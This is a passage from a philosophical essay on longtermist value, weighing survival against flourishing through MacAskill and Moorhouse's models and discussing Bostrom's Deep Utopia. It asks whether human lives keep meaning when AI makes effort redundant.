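*S*, which he calls Surviving, is the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that almost guarantees a worthless future. Such catastrophes include extinction and a takeover by AI systems that care about nothing of value. *F*, which he calls Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. It measures how well the whole world fares, including animals and digital minds, so it can be low even when people are thriving.

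His illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, are *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. With the risk unchanged, raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would achieve the same increase, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Raising *F* to 1 would give 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times the gain from removing every risk of catastrophe.

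A complete fix for flourishing would gain *S*(1 − *F*), and a complete fix for survival would gain (1 − *S*)*F*, so fixing flourishing gains more whenever *S* is larger than *F*. Even someone who gives humanity only a 30 percent chance of surviving, but agrees that *F* is 10 percent, should therefore think that more value is at stake in flourishing.

The figure for *F* is much harder to defend than the figure for *S*. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's short introduction to the series, cites published estimates of the risks to survival. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4 percent, a survey of superforecasters put it at 1 percent, and Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe of any kind this century at 16 percent. Nobody has a track record of predicting what fraction of the best feasible value a civilisation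 will achieve, so the 10 percent figure for *F* rests on philosophical argument.

In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell give another reason to think that preventing a catastrophe gains less than it seems to. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and *F* at 1 percent. The averages are still 20 and 10 percent, as before. But a prevented catastrophe is 19 times as likely to have threatened the badly run world, so the future that is saved is worth, on average, only 1.9 percent of the best.

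Under thin success, no catastrophe occurs, so *S* is 1. Most value would then go unrealised only if *F* is really so low.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many of the futures in which we survive come anywhere near the best feasible one. They call a future *near-best*, or a *eutopia*, if it is worth at least 90 percent of the best feasible one on the gamble scale, and *mostly-great* if it is worth at least 50 percent.

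Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is *common-sense utopia*, a happy, free and peaceful world of a hundred billion people. Its people can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, and non-biological beings suffer very little. An easygoing liberal, who thinks abundance and personal freedom are basically enough, would call it at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it could contain serious flaws that its inhabitants would not notice and that more wealth would not remove.

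One problem is the treatment of digital beings, who might vastly outnumber humans. Even if few of them suffered much, people could still own them, run each one for a single task and then switch it off. If it is wrong to own a being with moral status even when it enjoys its work, or if death is bad in itself, people would be doing something terrible on an enormous scale. Giving digital beings the vote is risky too, because if they could multiply quickly, they would soon form the majority and control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values have a special importance might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

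The inhabitants might also act on a wrong theory of wellbeing. If they fill other star systems with beings in permanent bliss, objective list theorists will say that most of those systems' resources have been wasted. Hedonists will say the same if the inhabitants fill them with people who strive, learn and make friends.

It also matters who gets those star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could speed up industry enough for space settlement to begin within years or decades, and that the early settlers would capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have. If people may keep whatever they reach first, a tiny number of the most willing and able could end up with most of those resources. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many shares will go to people who have no use for them or who use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would regard any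 large settlement as a catastrophe and prefer to leave most of the cosmos alone, while other people would see an untouched cosmos as a waste of places where someone could have lived well.

These examples show that a happy world could have a grave flaw, but not that it probably would. Several of them are opposites, so they can't all be mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill's best evidence about likelihood is historical. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or something comparable, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. According to most moral outlooks, the present also contains a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think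 most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any one of them is, the world contains an enormous error that many people don't recognise.

An easygoing liberal can answer that wealth and education helped to end many old wrongs and may end those that remain. Factory farming counts against this answer because it developed in rich, educated societies.

### Value as a product of factors

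Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's good features should be multiplied together rather than added, so a single flaw could remove most of its value. If the features were added, this would rarely happen. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it has no diversity, and so could a world of happy, varied drones because it has no autonomy.

In one toy model, the value of a future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the product averages (1/2)^*N*, which is 1/32, or about 0.03, with five factors. The median five-factor future scores about 0.009, one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If a future has six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the factors average 0.78, but the single low one reduces the product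 to 0.02.

For this example they treat the 99.9th-percentile future as the best feasible one, although their own definition uses the 99.99th percentile. The 99.9th-percentile future scores 0.48 and the 75th-percentile future scores 0.034, which is about 7 percent of the best. Under their own definition, the best future scores about 0.64, and the 75th-percentile future achieves about 5 percent of that.

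The results are sensitive to the assumptions, and independence is an obvious one to question. Suppose all five factors moved together, so that a future scoring *u* on one scored *u* on all. Its value would be *u*⁵, and the mean would be the integral of *u*⁵ from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, more than five times the original mean.

| How the five factors combine | Mean | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures at least half as good as the 99.9th |
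|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Multiplied, all moving together | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 69% |

The true degree of independence probably lies between the two upper rows. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about space too, and MacAskill and Trammell make a similar assumption in their supplement when they contrast well-run worlds with badly run ones. Other factors may conflict, as personal freedom and the prevention of suffering sometimes do. Even if all the factors were perfectly correlated, the average future would achieve only about a sixth of the value of the best one.

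Multiplying the factors matters far more. If we average the same five independent factors instead, more than two-thirds of futures are mostly great. So the model shows what follows if a single failure can ruin a future, but it gives us no independent reason to believe that one can.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't involve counting factors. They call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best by its standards, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. To make this precise, they suppose that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. If the probability of a mostly-great future is then very low by the standards of some view, say below 1 percent, the view is fussy. (A fussy view doesn't imply that we will miss the target, since people might agree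 on what is good and aim at it, or trade with those who do.)

On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A society that filled all of those galaxies could still fall short by using their resources less well. If each parcel of resources contributes to the total separately, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement everywhere.

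Moorhouse and MacAskill think almost every other arrangement would yield far less, because the best experiences seem to be far better than the rest. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They also cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They concede that Russell was probably exaggerating. A factor of two between somebody's top two experiences is also weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But scale alone makes a linear view fussy, so the conclusion depends little on this evidence.

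Many people will find the linear ideal unattractive. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a vast population living varied, fulfilling lives with an equally large one in which everyone lives an identical copy of the highest-scoring life. The institute expects most people to prefer the varied world by a wide margin, and reports that MacAskill himself has become troubled by where optimising wellbeing leads.

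Another problem with linear views is that they rate a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. One way to avoid this is to hold that value is *bounded*, meaning that no world can be better than some fixed limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit usually doesn't make a view easygoing, though it might seem to let a civilisation get close to the best outcome without using everything. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the value curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is linear in practice.

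An easygoing view must therefore apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes, and set it low enough for humanity to get near it. Even then, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) starts at 0 and approaches 1. If common-sense utopia around one star contains one unit of good, its value is *f*(1) = 1/2, and it only just counts as mostly great. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses one star's worth of resources for something as bad as common-sense utopia is good.

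- If we apply *f* to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the value is *f*(10²²) − *f*(1), which is a hair below 1/2. A flaw of one part in 10²² has stopped the future from being mostly great.
- If we subtract the bad from the good and then apply *f*, the value is *f*(10²² − 1), which is practically 1. The flaw makes almost no difference.

The joint method in the lower line gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of joy to balance them has a total value of zero, so it is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star raises the total to one unit and makes the entire future mostly great. They also object that such a view can favour an option that lowers the universe's chance of reaching some levels of value without raising its chance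 of reaching any others. And if there is no limit on how bad a future can be, even a small chance of a terrible one can make extinction look attractive.

The fussy views also have serious defects. Linear views favour the 0.001 percent gamble. On the separate method, a future with 10²² stars, only one of them terrible, is no better than a single star with a common-sense utopia around it. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoingness is unlikely partly because so few kinds of view support it, but the number of kinds of view that support a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. Someone may be more confident that common-sense utopia is close to the best than they are of any principle about infinite universes. They can reasonably keep the joint method, or decide that the goodness of whole futures can't be put into numbers.

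If we're unsure which view is right, we could set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, then average the values according to our confidence in each view. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal confidence in all three, it averages 0.53 and counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it gives unbounded views less weight the larger the universe turns out to be. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought, and it would be absurd for that discovery to make unbounded views irrelevant.

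However, their alternatives give different results. They compare a safe option with a daring one. The safe option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of eutopia and extinction. The daring option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of dystopia. The method they reject strongly favours the safe option. A method that equalises the spread of values across the views rates the two about the same, and one that compares the views in pairs rates the daring option far higher. They draw no strong conclusion from this, though they think the more plausible methods give unbounded views more influence.

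### An 8 percent chance of the best

Because the scale is built from gambles, we can restate the toy model's results as choices. If a 75th-percentile future is worth 7 percent of the best feasible future, then an 8 percent chance of the best, with a 92 percent chance of extinction, is better than a guaranteed 75th-percentile future. Almost nobody will agree at first. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, an online summary of the essay, presents a similar choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 10 percent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. It concedes that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but maintains that the intuition is mistaken.

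Several things could distort the intuition. We may be thinking of our own deaths, although the summary puts the extinction a few hundred years away so that nobody now alive would die in it. We may also be thinking that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by separating what we should hope for from what we may choose, so someone can think the gamble is better but wrong to take. Finally, we can picture common-sense utopia but not the best feasible future. People used to living in common-sense utopia might come to see it as far from the best.

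But correcting for all this may not be enough to make the gamble attractive, and the intuition is harder to dismiss than an ordinary bias because such judgements define how much the future is worth on a person's moral view. If someone has allowed for fear, duty and a weak imagination, and still thinks the 8 percent gamble is worse, then the future is worth more than 0.08 on their view.

The toy model can accommodate this person if we keep its five factors but make the value of each future the fifth root of their product. The 75th-percentile future then scores 0.51 and the 99.9th-percentile future scores 0.86, so the first is worth 59 percent as much as the second, instead of 7 percent. Both versions rank every future in the same order, so we can't choose between them by asking which futures are better. We have to rely on judgements about gambles, which Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to distrust.

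Their comparisons with ordinary life don't help much. They plausibly suggest that someone with chronic pain but an otherwise excellent life might be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone for whom everything goes well. But if such a life were worth only 7 percent of a pain-free one, the patient should welcome an operation with an 8 percent chance of a cure and a 92 percent chance of death. A few people in terrible pain might, but most people with one serious problem and much else to live for would refuse.

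The gamble therefore discredits the toy model as a measurement of value, although the model still illustrates how one flaw could outweigh many strengths. The gamble does not refute a committed linear utilitarian, because they accept it and far more extreme ones. Our confidence that *F* is near 10 percent should depend largely on how much we believe something close to a linear view.

### What readers objected to, and who loses

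Readers of the series have also questioned whether a narrow target is worth aiming at. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for eutopia to an expedition to an island. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader accepted that the target is narrow but preferred to compare society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The reader argued that if we will probably miss the island, we might do better to improve the ship and look for very good waters that are easy to reach. MacAskill also rejects steering towards any particular ideal, and he thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may be unable to raise *F*.

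One commenter on the forum version of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* noted that rights for digital beings might protect them from harm but could leave humans hopelessly outnumbered and powerless, and thought that preventing extinction was often a more dependable way to do good. Another replied that many people would consider a world of happy digital beings to be flourishing even if those beings had disempowered humans. That reply makes sense only if flourishing means how well things go for the world as a whole. Such a future could have a high *F* and still be a disaster for humans.

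The same discussion covered the possibility that survival could be bad, for instance if people create digital minds for their own use and those minds suffer. MacAskill agreed that this was important. The toy model can't represent such a future, because none of its factors can drop below zero. Moorhouse grants in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series leaves out futures worse than extinction, and says this was to keep the argument focused, not because he thinks them negligible or very unlikely. If they are at all common, *F* is lower than the model implies, and some of the loss consists of suffering.

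If the hundred billion people in common-sense utopia leave 20 billion galaxies empty, most of the loss consists of lives that never begin, and nobody exists to suffer it. Utilitarians who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing will still regard the loss as immense, but someone who judges a future by how it goes for the people in it may not count it as a loss. The other flaws can have victims. A digital being that people own and delete may be wronged, and an objective list theorist will say that beings who have only bliss are badly off.

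Moorhouse worries about a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure how good a future is. Describing a future as only a tiny fraction as good as the best one makes it sound barren, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and there could be far more of them than humanity has enjoyed so far. Forethought's introduction makes a comparison with Cockaigne, the medieval myth of a land where everyone stays young and there is always plenty to eat. Medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, and those countries are very far from perfect but much better to live in than a medieval village.

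The argument from lost potential gives us reason to expect the world to be less valuable than it could be, though how much less depends heavily on which moral view is right. But it gives the people of common-sense utopia no grounds for complaint on their own behalf. To show that thin success would be bad for the people who live through it, we would have to find something that goes wrong in their own lives.

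## The argument that life loses its purpose when effort is not needed

Many people who picture a future of obedient AI and plentiful goods worry that its inhabitants would have nothing worth doing. If a machine can do everything better, anyone who works, studies or helps a neighbour seems to be wasting their time. This would be a loss in the inhabitants' own lives, unlike the loss from leaving galaxies unsettled. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case of a "solved world", where human effort serves no practical purpose, and asks what people would live for.

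### Purpose, meaning and enjoyment

A person has *purpose* when they have reasons to act. A life has *meaning* when it matters or makes sense. *Enjoyment* is how good the life feels to the person living it. A person can have one of these without another. A nurse on a bad night shift has many reasons to act but may enjoy very little of the work. A man doing crosswords on a beach has both enjoyment and a reason to act, but he is unlikely to say that the crosswords give his life meaning. A dissident in solitary confinement may find his life full of meaning even on days when there is nothing he can do.

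Abundance doesn't seem to threaten enjoyment. Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten starts from the worst case, in which people can think of nothing to do and settle for *wireheading*, the direct production of bliss in the brain. By then, wireheading would be safe and much better than any present drug. Technicians could also add a feeling of meaning, since people already describe some drug trips as the most meaningful experiences of their lives. So nobody would have to feel bored or empty. But people might feel that their lives mattered and be mistaken, which will trouble anyone who would refuse to enter the experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that simulates a pleasant life.

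We do many things because they need doing and nobody else will do them. Abundance threatens purpose by removing such reasons, but it threatens meaning only if a meaningful life depends on having them.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. Under *shallow redundancy*, the world no longer needs human paid work. Hammerton (2024), in a review that shares the title of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom finds this problem "relatively superficial". His remedy is a leisure culture that would educate people for art, sport, conversation, nature and spiritual life instead of employment. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* highlights his best comparison, which is that we don't think of retirement or the end of child labour as disasters, although both leave large numbers of people without jobs. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because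 most retired people have worked and most children expect to, so neither group shows what happens to people who never expect anyone to need their work.

Under *deep redundancy*, almost no human effort, paid or unpaid, is needed for any practical end. Bostrom calls such a world *post-instrumental*. He also supposes that human nature has become fully malleable, so people can redesign their bodies and minds.

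Thin success doesn't require anything so extreme. People might still have to practise their scales and sit with a sick parent, and even paid work might survive. *What will remain for people to do* identifies three limits on its disappearance. People might keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that machines are better at those tasks too but are more valuable elsewhere. Customers might prefer some things done by a human. And some decisions might seem to require human moral judgement. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant for a while, but not once AI becomes cheap and better at almost everything. (Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building such systems.)

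Hammerton notes that many readers will therefore see deep redundancy as a low priority. Bostrom answers that extreme conditions can reveal what our values are made of, much as a particle accelerator reveals what matter is made of. In ordinary life, most worthwhile activities are both useful and enjoyable, so we can't easily tell which makes them worth doing. It would be easier to tell in a solved world, where they would no longer be useful.

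### Exercise, learning and parenting

Removing the practical reason for an activity can deprive people of something they would have valued for itself. In one of Bostrom's examples, tiny machines condition people's bodies while they sleep, and a pill might do as well. A woman who runs only for her health could then stop, and she would lose no more than people lost when they stopped carrying water from a well. If she also likes the cold air and running with friends, she would still have those reasons to run. But she took up running for her health, and her health is why she still goes on wet mornings. If nobody needed exercise, fewer people would run for long enough to find out that they loved it.

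Learning is similar, although the technology is much harder. As Bostrom told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, a machine that wrote French into a student's brain would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and alter them without damaging her memory or personality. Suppose mature superintelligence could do this overnight. If the student wants French so that she can read Proust, she gets to Proust sooner and misses only the work of memorizing verbs. If she enjoys working things out, she has a reason to refuse, although refusing means choosing to stay ignorant for a while. Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might do this, saving some mysteries for later.

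Overnight learning completely removes one kind of reason to study. A medical student puts up with anatomy today because patients will one day depend on what she knows. Someone who memorises the same bones in a solved world may enjoy it, but it won't help any patients.

In the conversation with Bi, the parenting example is a robot that is better than any human at changing nappies, teaching and emotional support. Bi would bet that most parents still wouldn't leave all the parenting to it, and Bostrom thinks they would have good reason. Even if a robot replaced a mother so perfectly that nobody noticed, the child would lose a continuing relationship with a particular person.

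This reason is stronger than the runner's or the language student's because it doesn't depend on the mother enjoying herself. But a loving mother also wants what is best for her child. If the robot is better at spotting meningitis, she should let it check him, and insisting on doing it herself would be selfish. So her reason applies only to the parts of parenting where the child wants or needs her in particular. We don't know how much of parenting that would be, and a child who has had a tireless robot from birth might want his mother less than children do now.

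### The argument, and a more modest version

We can put the worry about meaning as an argument with three premises.

1. A life has meaning only if the person achieves something worthwhile or somebody needs them.
2. A person achieves something, or is needed, only if their own effort makes a difference to how things turn out.
3. In a post-instrumental world, a person's own effort rarely makes such a difference.
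4. So in a post-instrumental world, few lives have meaning.

Some academic theories of meaning support a similar conclusion. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that, on this theory, life in a deep utopia would lack something essential.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, defend a more modest claim about ordinary workplaces. They don't hold that a life without achievement is meaningless, only that it is worse than the same life with achievement. On their account, the size of an achievement depends on four things:

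- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, as opposed to luck or other causes
- how much effort, time and stress the person put in
- how voluntary the person's actions were

An *achievement gap* opens when a machine takes over people's contribution and effort while the result stays as good as before. In Danaher and Nyholm's example, engineers who design a car that machines then build have done the creative part. If an algorithm designs the car and people assemble it under instruction, they still have jobs, and the car may even be better, but they can claim much less of the credit. Enjoying the job wouldn't close the gap. Danaher and Nyholm follow the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks meaning requires both that people care about what they do and that it has value from a wider point of view.

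Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, replies that the claim rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Automation almost always reduces achievement in some tasks, but that doesn't mean there is less achievement overall. A biologist with a thousand AI assistants might take on a disease that used to need a whole institute, and directing the assistants well would be a considerable achievement.

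This reply depends on people still directing the work. If AI systems also choose which disease to study and how to study it, the biologist becomes more like the people who assemble the algorithm's car, and under full automation she has nothing to do in the laboratory. So the achievement gap, a weak worry when people use AI as a tool, becomes a much stronger one when AI replaces them.

### Meaning without achievement

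Bostrom offers what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties.

Even if meaning requires achievement or being needed, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and rich experience could compensate for its loss. A life with little meaning might still be very good because it is full of what he calls "heartrending beauty", though people might have to enhance their minds to appreciate it. He admits that even the value of reading Shakespeare might run out after a few decades, but thinks some smaller pleasures renew themselves, so that a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be no worse than the one you had a century earlier.

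Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh meaning against pleasure, so we can't tell whether the compensation is enough. This isn't a problem for hedonists, who don't think anything needed compensating. But someone who counts achievement as a separate good could agree about the tea and still think the people drinking it had lost more than they gained.

Bostrom's direct attack on the premise is more interesting. He points out that a virtuous person can love and appreciate what is good without producing any of it, and a deep utopia would offer far more to appreciate than our world does. Such appreciation can be enough for a meaningful life under the theory he develops, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

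We can test the premise on a more familiar case. Suppose illness has kept a woman in bed since childhood, and she has never produced anything that anyone relied on. She follows astronomy closely, loves music and is devoted to her brother. Few of us would say that her life has no meaning, even if we think the illness has taken something important from her. A defender of the premise could answer that her brother needs her. He probably does, but he needs her for herself rather than for any service she performs. If that counts as being needed, it's no longer obvious that machines would stop people from being needed.

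The reviewer Bayesian Investor suspects that the demand for purpose is partly cultural. Bostrom writes for people much like himself and only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which the reviewer considers a better argument than his main ones. That argument weakens any claim that all human beings need to achieve things. It is less comforting to people who already feel the need, because they can't drop it just because others live without it. Bostrom's utopians could edit the need out of their brains, but their contentment would then be no better evidence that their lives were good than the contentment of Huxley's conditioned citizens.

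So the first premise is too strong. Many people care a great deal about achievement and being useful as sources of meaning. Losing these would make their lives worse, but it wouldn't by itself make their lives meaningless.

### Games in utopia

A person might also achieve things that nobody needs. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games would be the main occupation of utopia. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts the clubs and the rules because they make the activity possible. In Suits's utopia, machines supply everything people want, so a man who builds his own house because he enjoys carpentry has chosen an inefficient method for the sake of the challenge. He is therefore playing a game too.

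If Suits is right, the second premise fails for achievement. The climber's effort isn't needed to get her to the top of Everest, since a helicopter could take her, but it is needed for her to have *climbed* Everest. Danaher and Nyholm's own account is consistent with this. They describe the victories of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who retired after losing to a machine, as neither good nor bad for the world, but they still think his excellence deserved praise.

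Amodei argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. If he spends a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, it hardly matters to him that someone somewhere is much faster. He thinks people in a world with powerful AI could still spend years on very difficult projects, as they now do when they found companies or try to become film actors. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not from economic labour.

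Amodei is surely right that a better performer doesn't make an activity pointless. But an amateur cyclist can also have a job in which customers rely on her. He grants that people can still contribute economically today and may get meaning from it, so his examples don't show how games would feel if they were all that anyone had. Gervet replies in *Does meaning require authorship?* that for many people meaning comes from being a cause and not just from enjoying the results. A scientist of this sort wants to have helped cure the disease, and even a very good game about curing one wouldn't console her.

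Critics of the games answer often say that chosen obstacles lack stakes, because nothing bad happens if you fail. Bostrom suggests some ingenious ways to add stakes. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alter their own brain to make sure of it, so that the climber has somebody to save. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the more natural case of a team playing in a tournament that its whole community cares about. He finds more appeal in an idea Bostrom mentions almost in passing, which is to have zones where the helpful machines don't operate, so that anyone who falls into a crevasse there really dies.

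Such zones would provide stakes, but they raise the unpleasant question of whether to rescue a dying climber who changes her mind and calls for help. Danger alone also wouldn't quite restore what the critics miss. A climber takes a real risk for the sake of the climb, while a lifeboat crew takes a similar risk because people are drowning. More dangerous games won't help someone who needs the lifeboat crew's kind of stake.

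This argument would also count against much of what people already do. Mountaineers, chess players and amateur choirs take on challenges that nobody needs them to overcome, and we don't usually pity them for it.

Alexander separately questions whether sport would survive. He imagines a computer that predicts from people's genes and training exactly how much weight each can lift. The best competitors would differ only in whether they had missed a training session, and people with better robot bodies might buy their victories. This might well ruin professional weightlifting. Amateurs seem less affected, since many already enter marathons with no chance of winning and a fairly good idea of their finishing time.

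Suits himself seems to have been uneasy. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which many utopians decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than houses built by machines and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. So even if the games were worth playing, some players could still be miserable because they wanted somebody to need the result.

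### Purposes only one person can serve

Even in a solved world, some things can be achieved only by a particular person. Only you can keep your promise to visit your father on Sunday, even if a machine could send him a more entertaining visitor, and only you can apologise to a friend you wronged. A scarf you knitted for your sister expresses something that a better, machine-made scarf would not. Alexander mentions a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, a wish that only they can fulfil. In all these cases the effort makes a difference, so the third premise is false of them.

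Religious ritual may be another example, since a robot can't fast on a person's behalf. Alexander wonders how well ritual would survive superhuman intelligence. If people worked out that every religion was false, the rituals would lose their point. If they worked out exactly how God rewarded each act of worship, going to church might feel like paying taxes.

Relationships look more durable. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that they will remain when machines can do everything else. Some could even support paid jobs. Bostrom says customers may insist on human priests, prostitutes and politicians.

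But friends now help each other in many practical ways, such as carrying sofas, lending money, and sitting up with each other's babies, and they build trust partly by helping when it is inconvenient. If neither friend ever needs anything, they can still enjoy each other's company, but they will have fewer chances to find out whether the friendship is any good. The blog Continuations adds that many groups are bad for their members, and that families can cause stress as well as provide meaning. Today, someone with a cruel family can often escape into work.

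People whom nobody particularly loves have the most to lose. A postman with no close friends can know that a whole street depends on him, without having to be charming or chosen. If people were needed only by those close to them, he would have to win affection, possibly in competition with AI companions that are funnier and never get tired. This seems to be the strongest surviving part of the argument. Deep redundancy leaves plenty of purposes, but it removes nearly all the ways of being useful to strangers, which are the ways most easily open to people without friends.

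Alexander concedes that he can't find a contribution people could make in Bostrom's utopia that is non-gimmicky, interesting and important to large numbers of living people. He adds that most people don't make such contributions now. Few people do revolutionise society, but many more do something modest that strangers would miss. He suggests politics as a possible exception, because even in a solved world someone would have to decide questions such as whether to rescue the climber who changes her mind. But ordinary people might have no part in those decisions.

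### A surplus of meaning, for some

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this worry is premature. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, to the point of exhaustion. He expects powerful AI to force humanity to rebuild every institution, from charities to film studios to governments, and he regards this as the most ambitious task in history. America needed about forty years to make good use of electricity, and although he expects AI to spread faster, he doesn't think one or two years will be enough for the rebuilding.

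Cowen expects people to work harder during this period, because those who learn to use AI early will get ahead of those who don't. He thinks the extra leisure will come later, and at 64 he doubts he'll see it unless AI greatly extends his life. He also expects people to care more about whether a human made something. An AI system might prove theorems better than any philosopher, but a love song means something different when the singer has been in love.

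This is a good objection to anyone who expects deep redundancy soon after thin success. As long as institutions need rebuilding and people insist on doing it, human effort will make an enormous difference. But the "surplus" in Cowen's talk is largely drama, urgency and hard work, and people can have all three without thinking that their lives matter more. He also thinks that perhaps two-thirds of London's well-paid, rule-following professionals could lose their position over 20 to 25 years. A fifty-year-old lawyer whose firm no longer wants her may have plenty of drama in her life, but not the kind that gives it purpose.

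The standard reply to fears about losing work is that people can find meaning in families, clubs, hobbies and volunteering, perhaps better meaning than their jobs gave them. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) concentrates on people who have already put years into their work. He accepts that these other sources exist but argues that they may not make up for the loss, because what can give a person's life meaning depends on the life they have already led. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming a translator can take up pottery and enjoy it, but pottery won't continue what she spent those years on.

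If this is right, shallow redundancy isn't as superficial as Bostrom suggests, at least for the first generation. Children who never trained for a profession wouldn't lose one, and a society could prepare them for leisure from the start. The problem therefore looks partly transitional, although for a person of fifty the transition may last the rest of her life.

### Designing AI for care

All of the purposes that survive redundancy have to matter to somebody. A promise gives you a reason to visit your father only if you care about keeping it. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that the ability to care is a set of skills, and that people could lose it by not practising. He thinks this is a deeper danger than the loss of practical know-how that usually goes by the name of enfeeblement. He describes four skills:

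- *Receptivity* is being open to things that strike us as important before we have worked out what use they are. A service that presents only options matched to our known tastes gives us less practice at it.
- *Articulation* is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can understand and act on.
- *Commitment under uncertainty* is staking ourselves on a person or project without a guarantee, and sometimes having the courage to give it up.
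- *Coordination* is making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing the damage when somebody doesn't.

Rousse complains that most current AI systems *cater* to people, meaning that they satisfy the immediate request. He wants designers to ask whether a system supports the user's own practice of these skills or replaces it. Suppose a man has let down a friend and asks an AI system for a letter of apology. A catering system would immediately write a beautiful one. A system designed for care might ask what he thinks he did wrong and what he intends to do about it, then help him put his answers into words. The second letter would probably be clumsier, but he would have done more of the apologising himself.

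The proposal fits the argument well, because an apology is one of the results that are partly lost when a person hands them over to a machine. It also fits because caring, as Rousse describes it, is never finished. One could always do more for a friendship, however well it is going, so friendship can't become a solved problem as fitness can.

However, his paper is a philosophical proposal and offers no experimental evidence that people who let AI write their letters come to care less about their friends. They might spend the time they save visiting those friends. He also considers caring morally neutral, since the members of a drug cartel care about their business. Practice at caring therefore doesn't guarantee that people will care about anything good.

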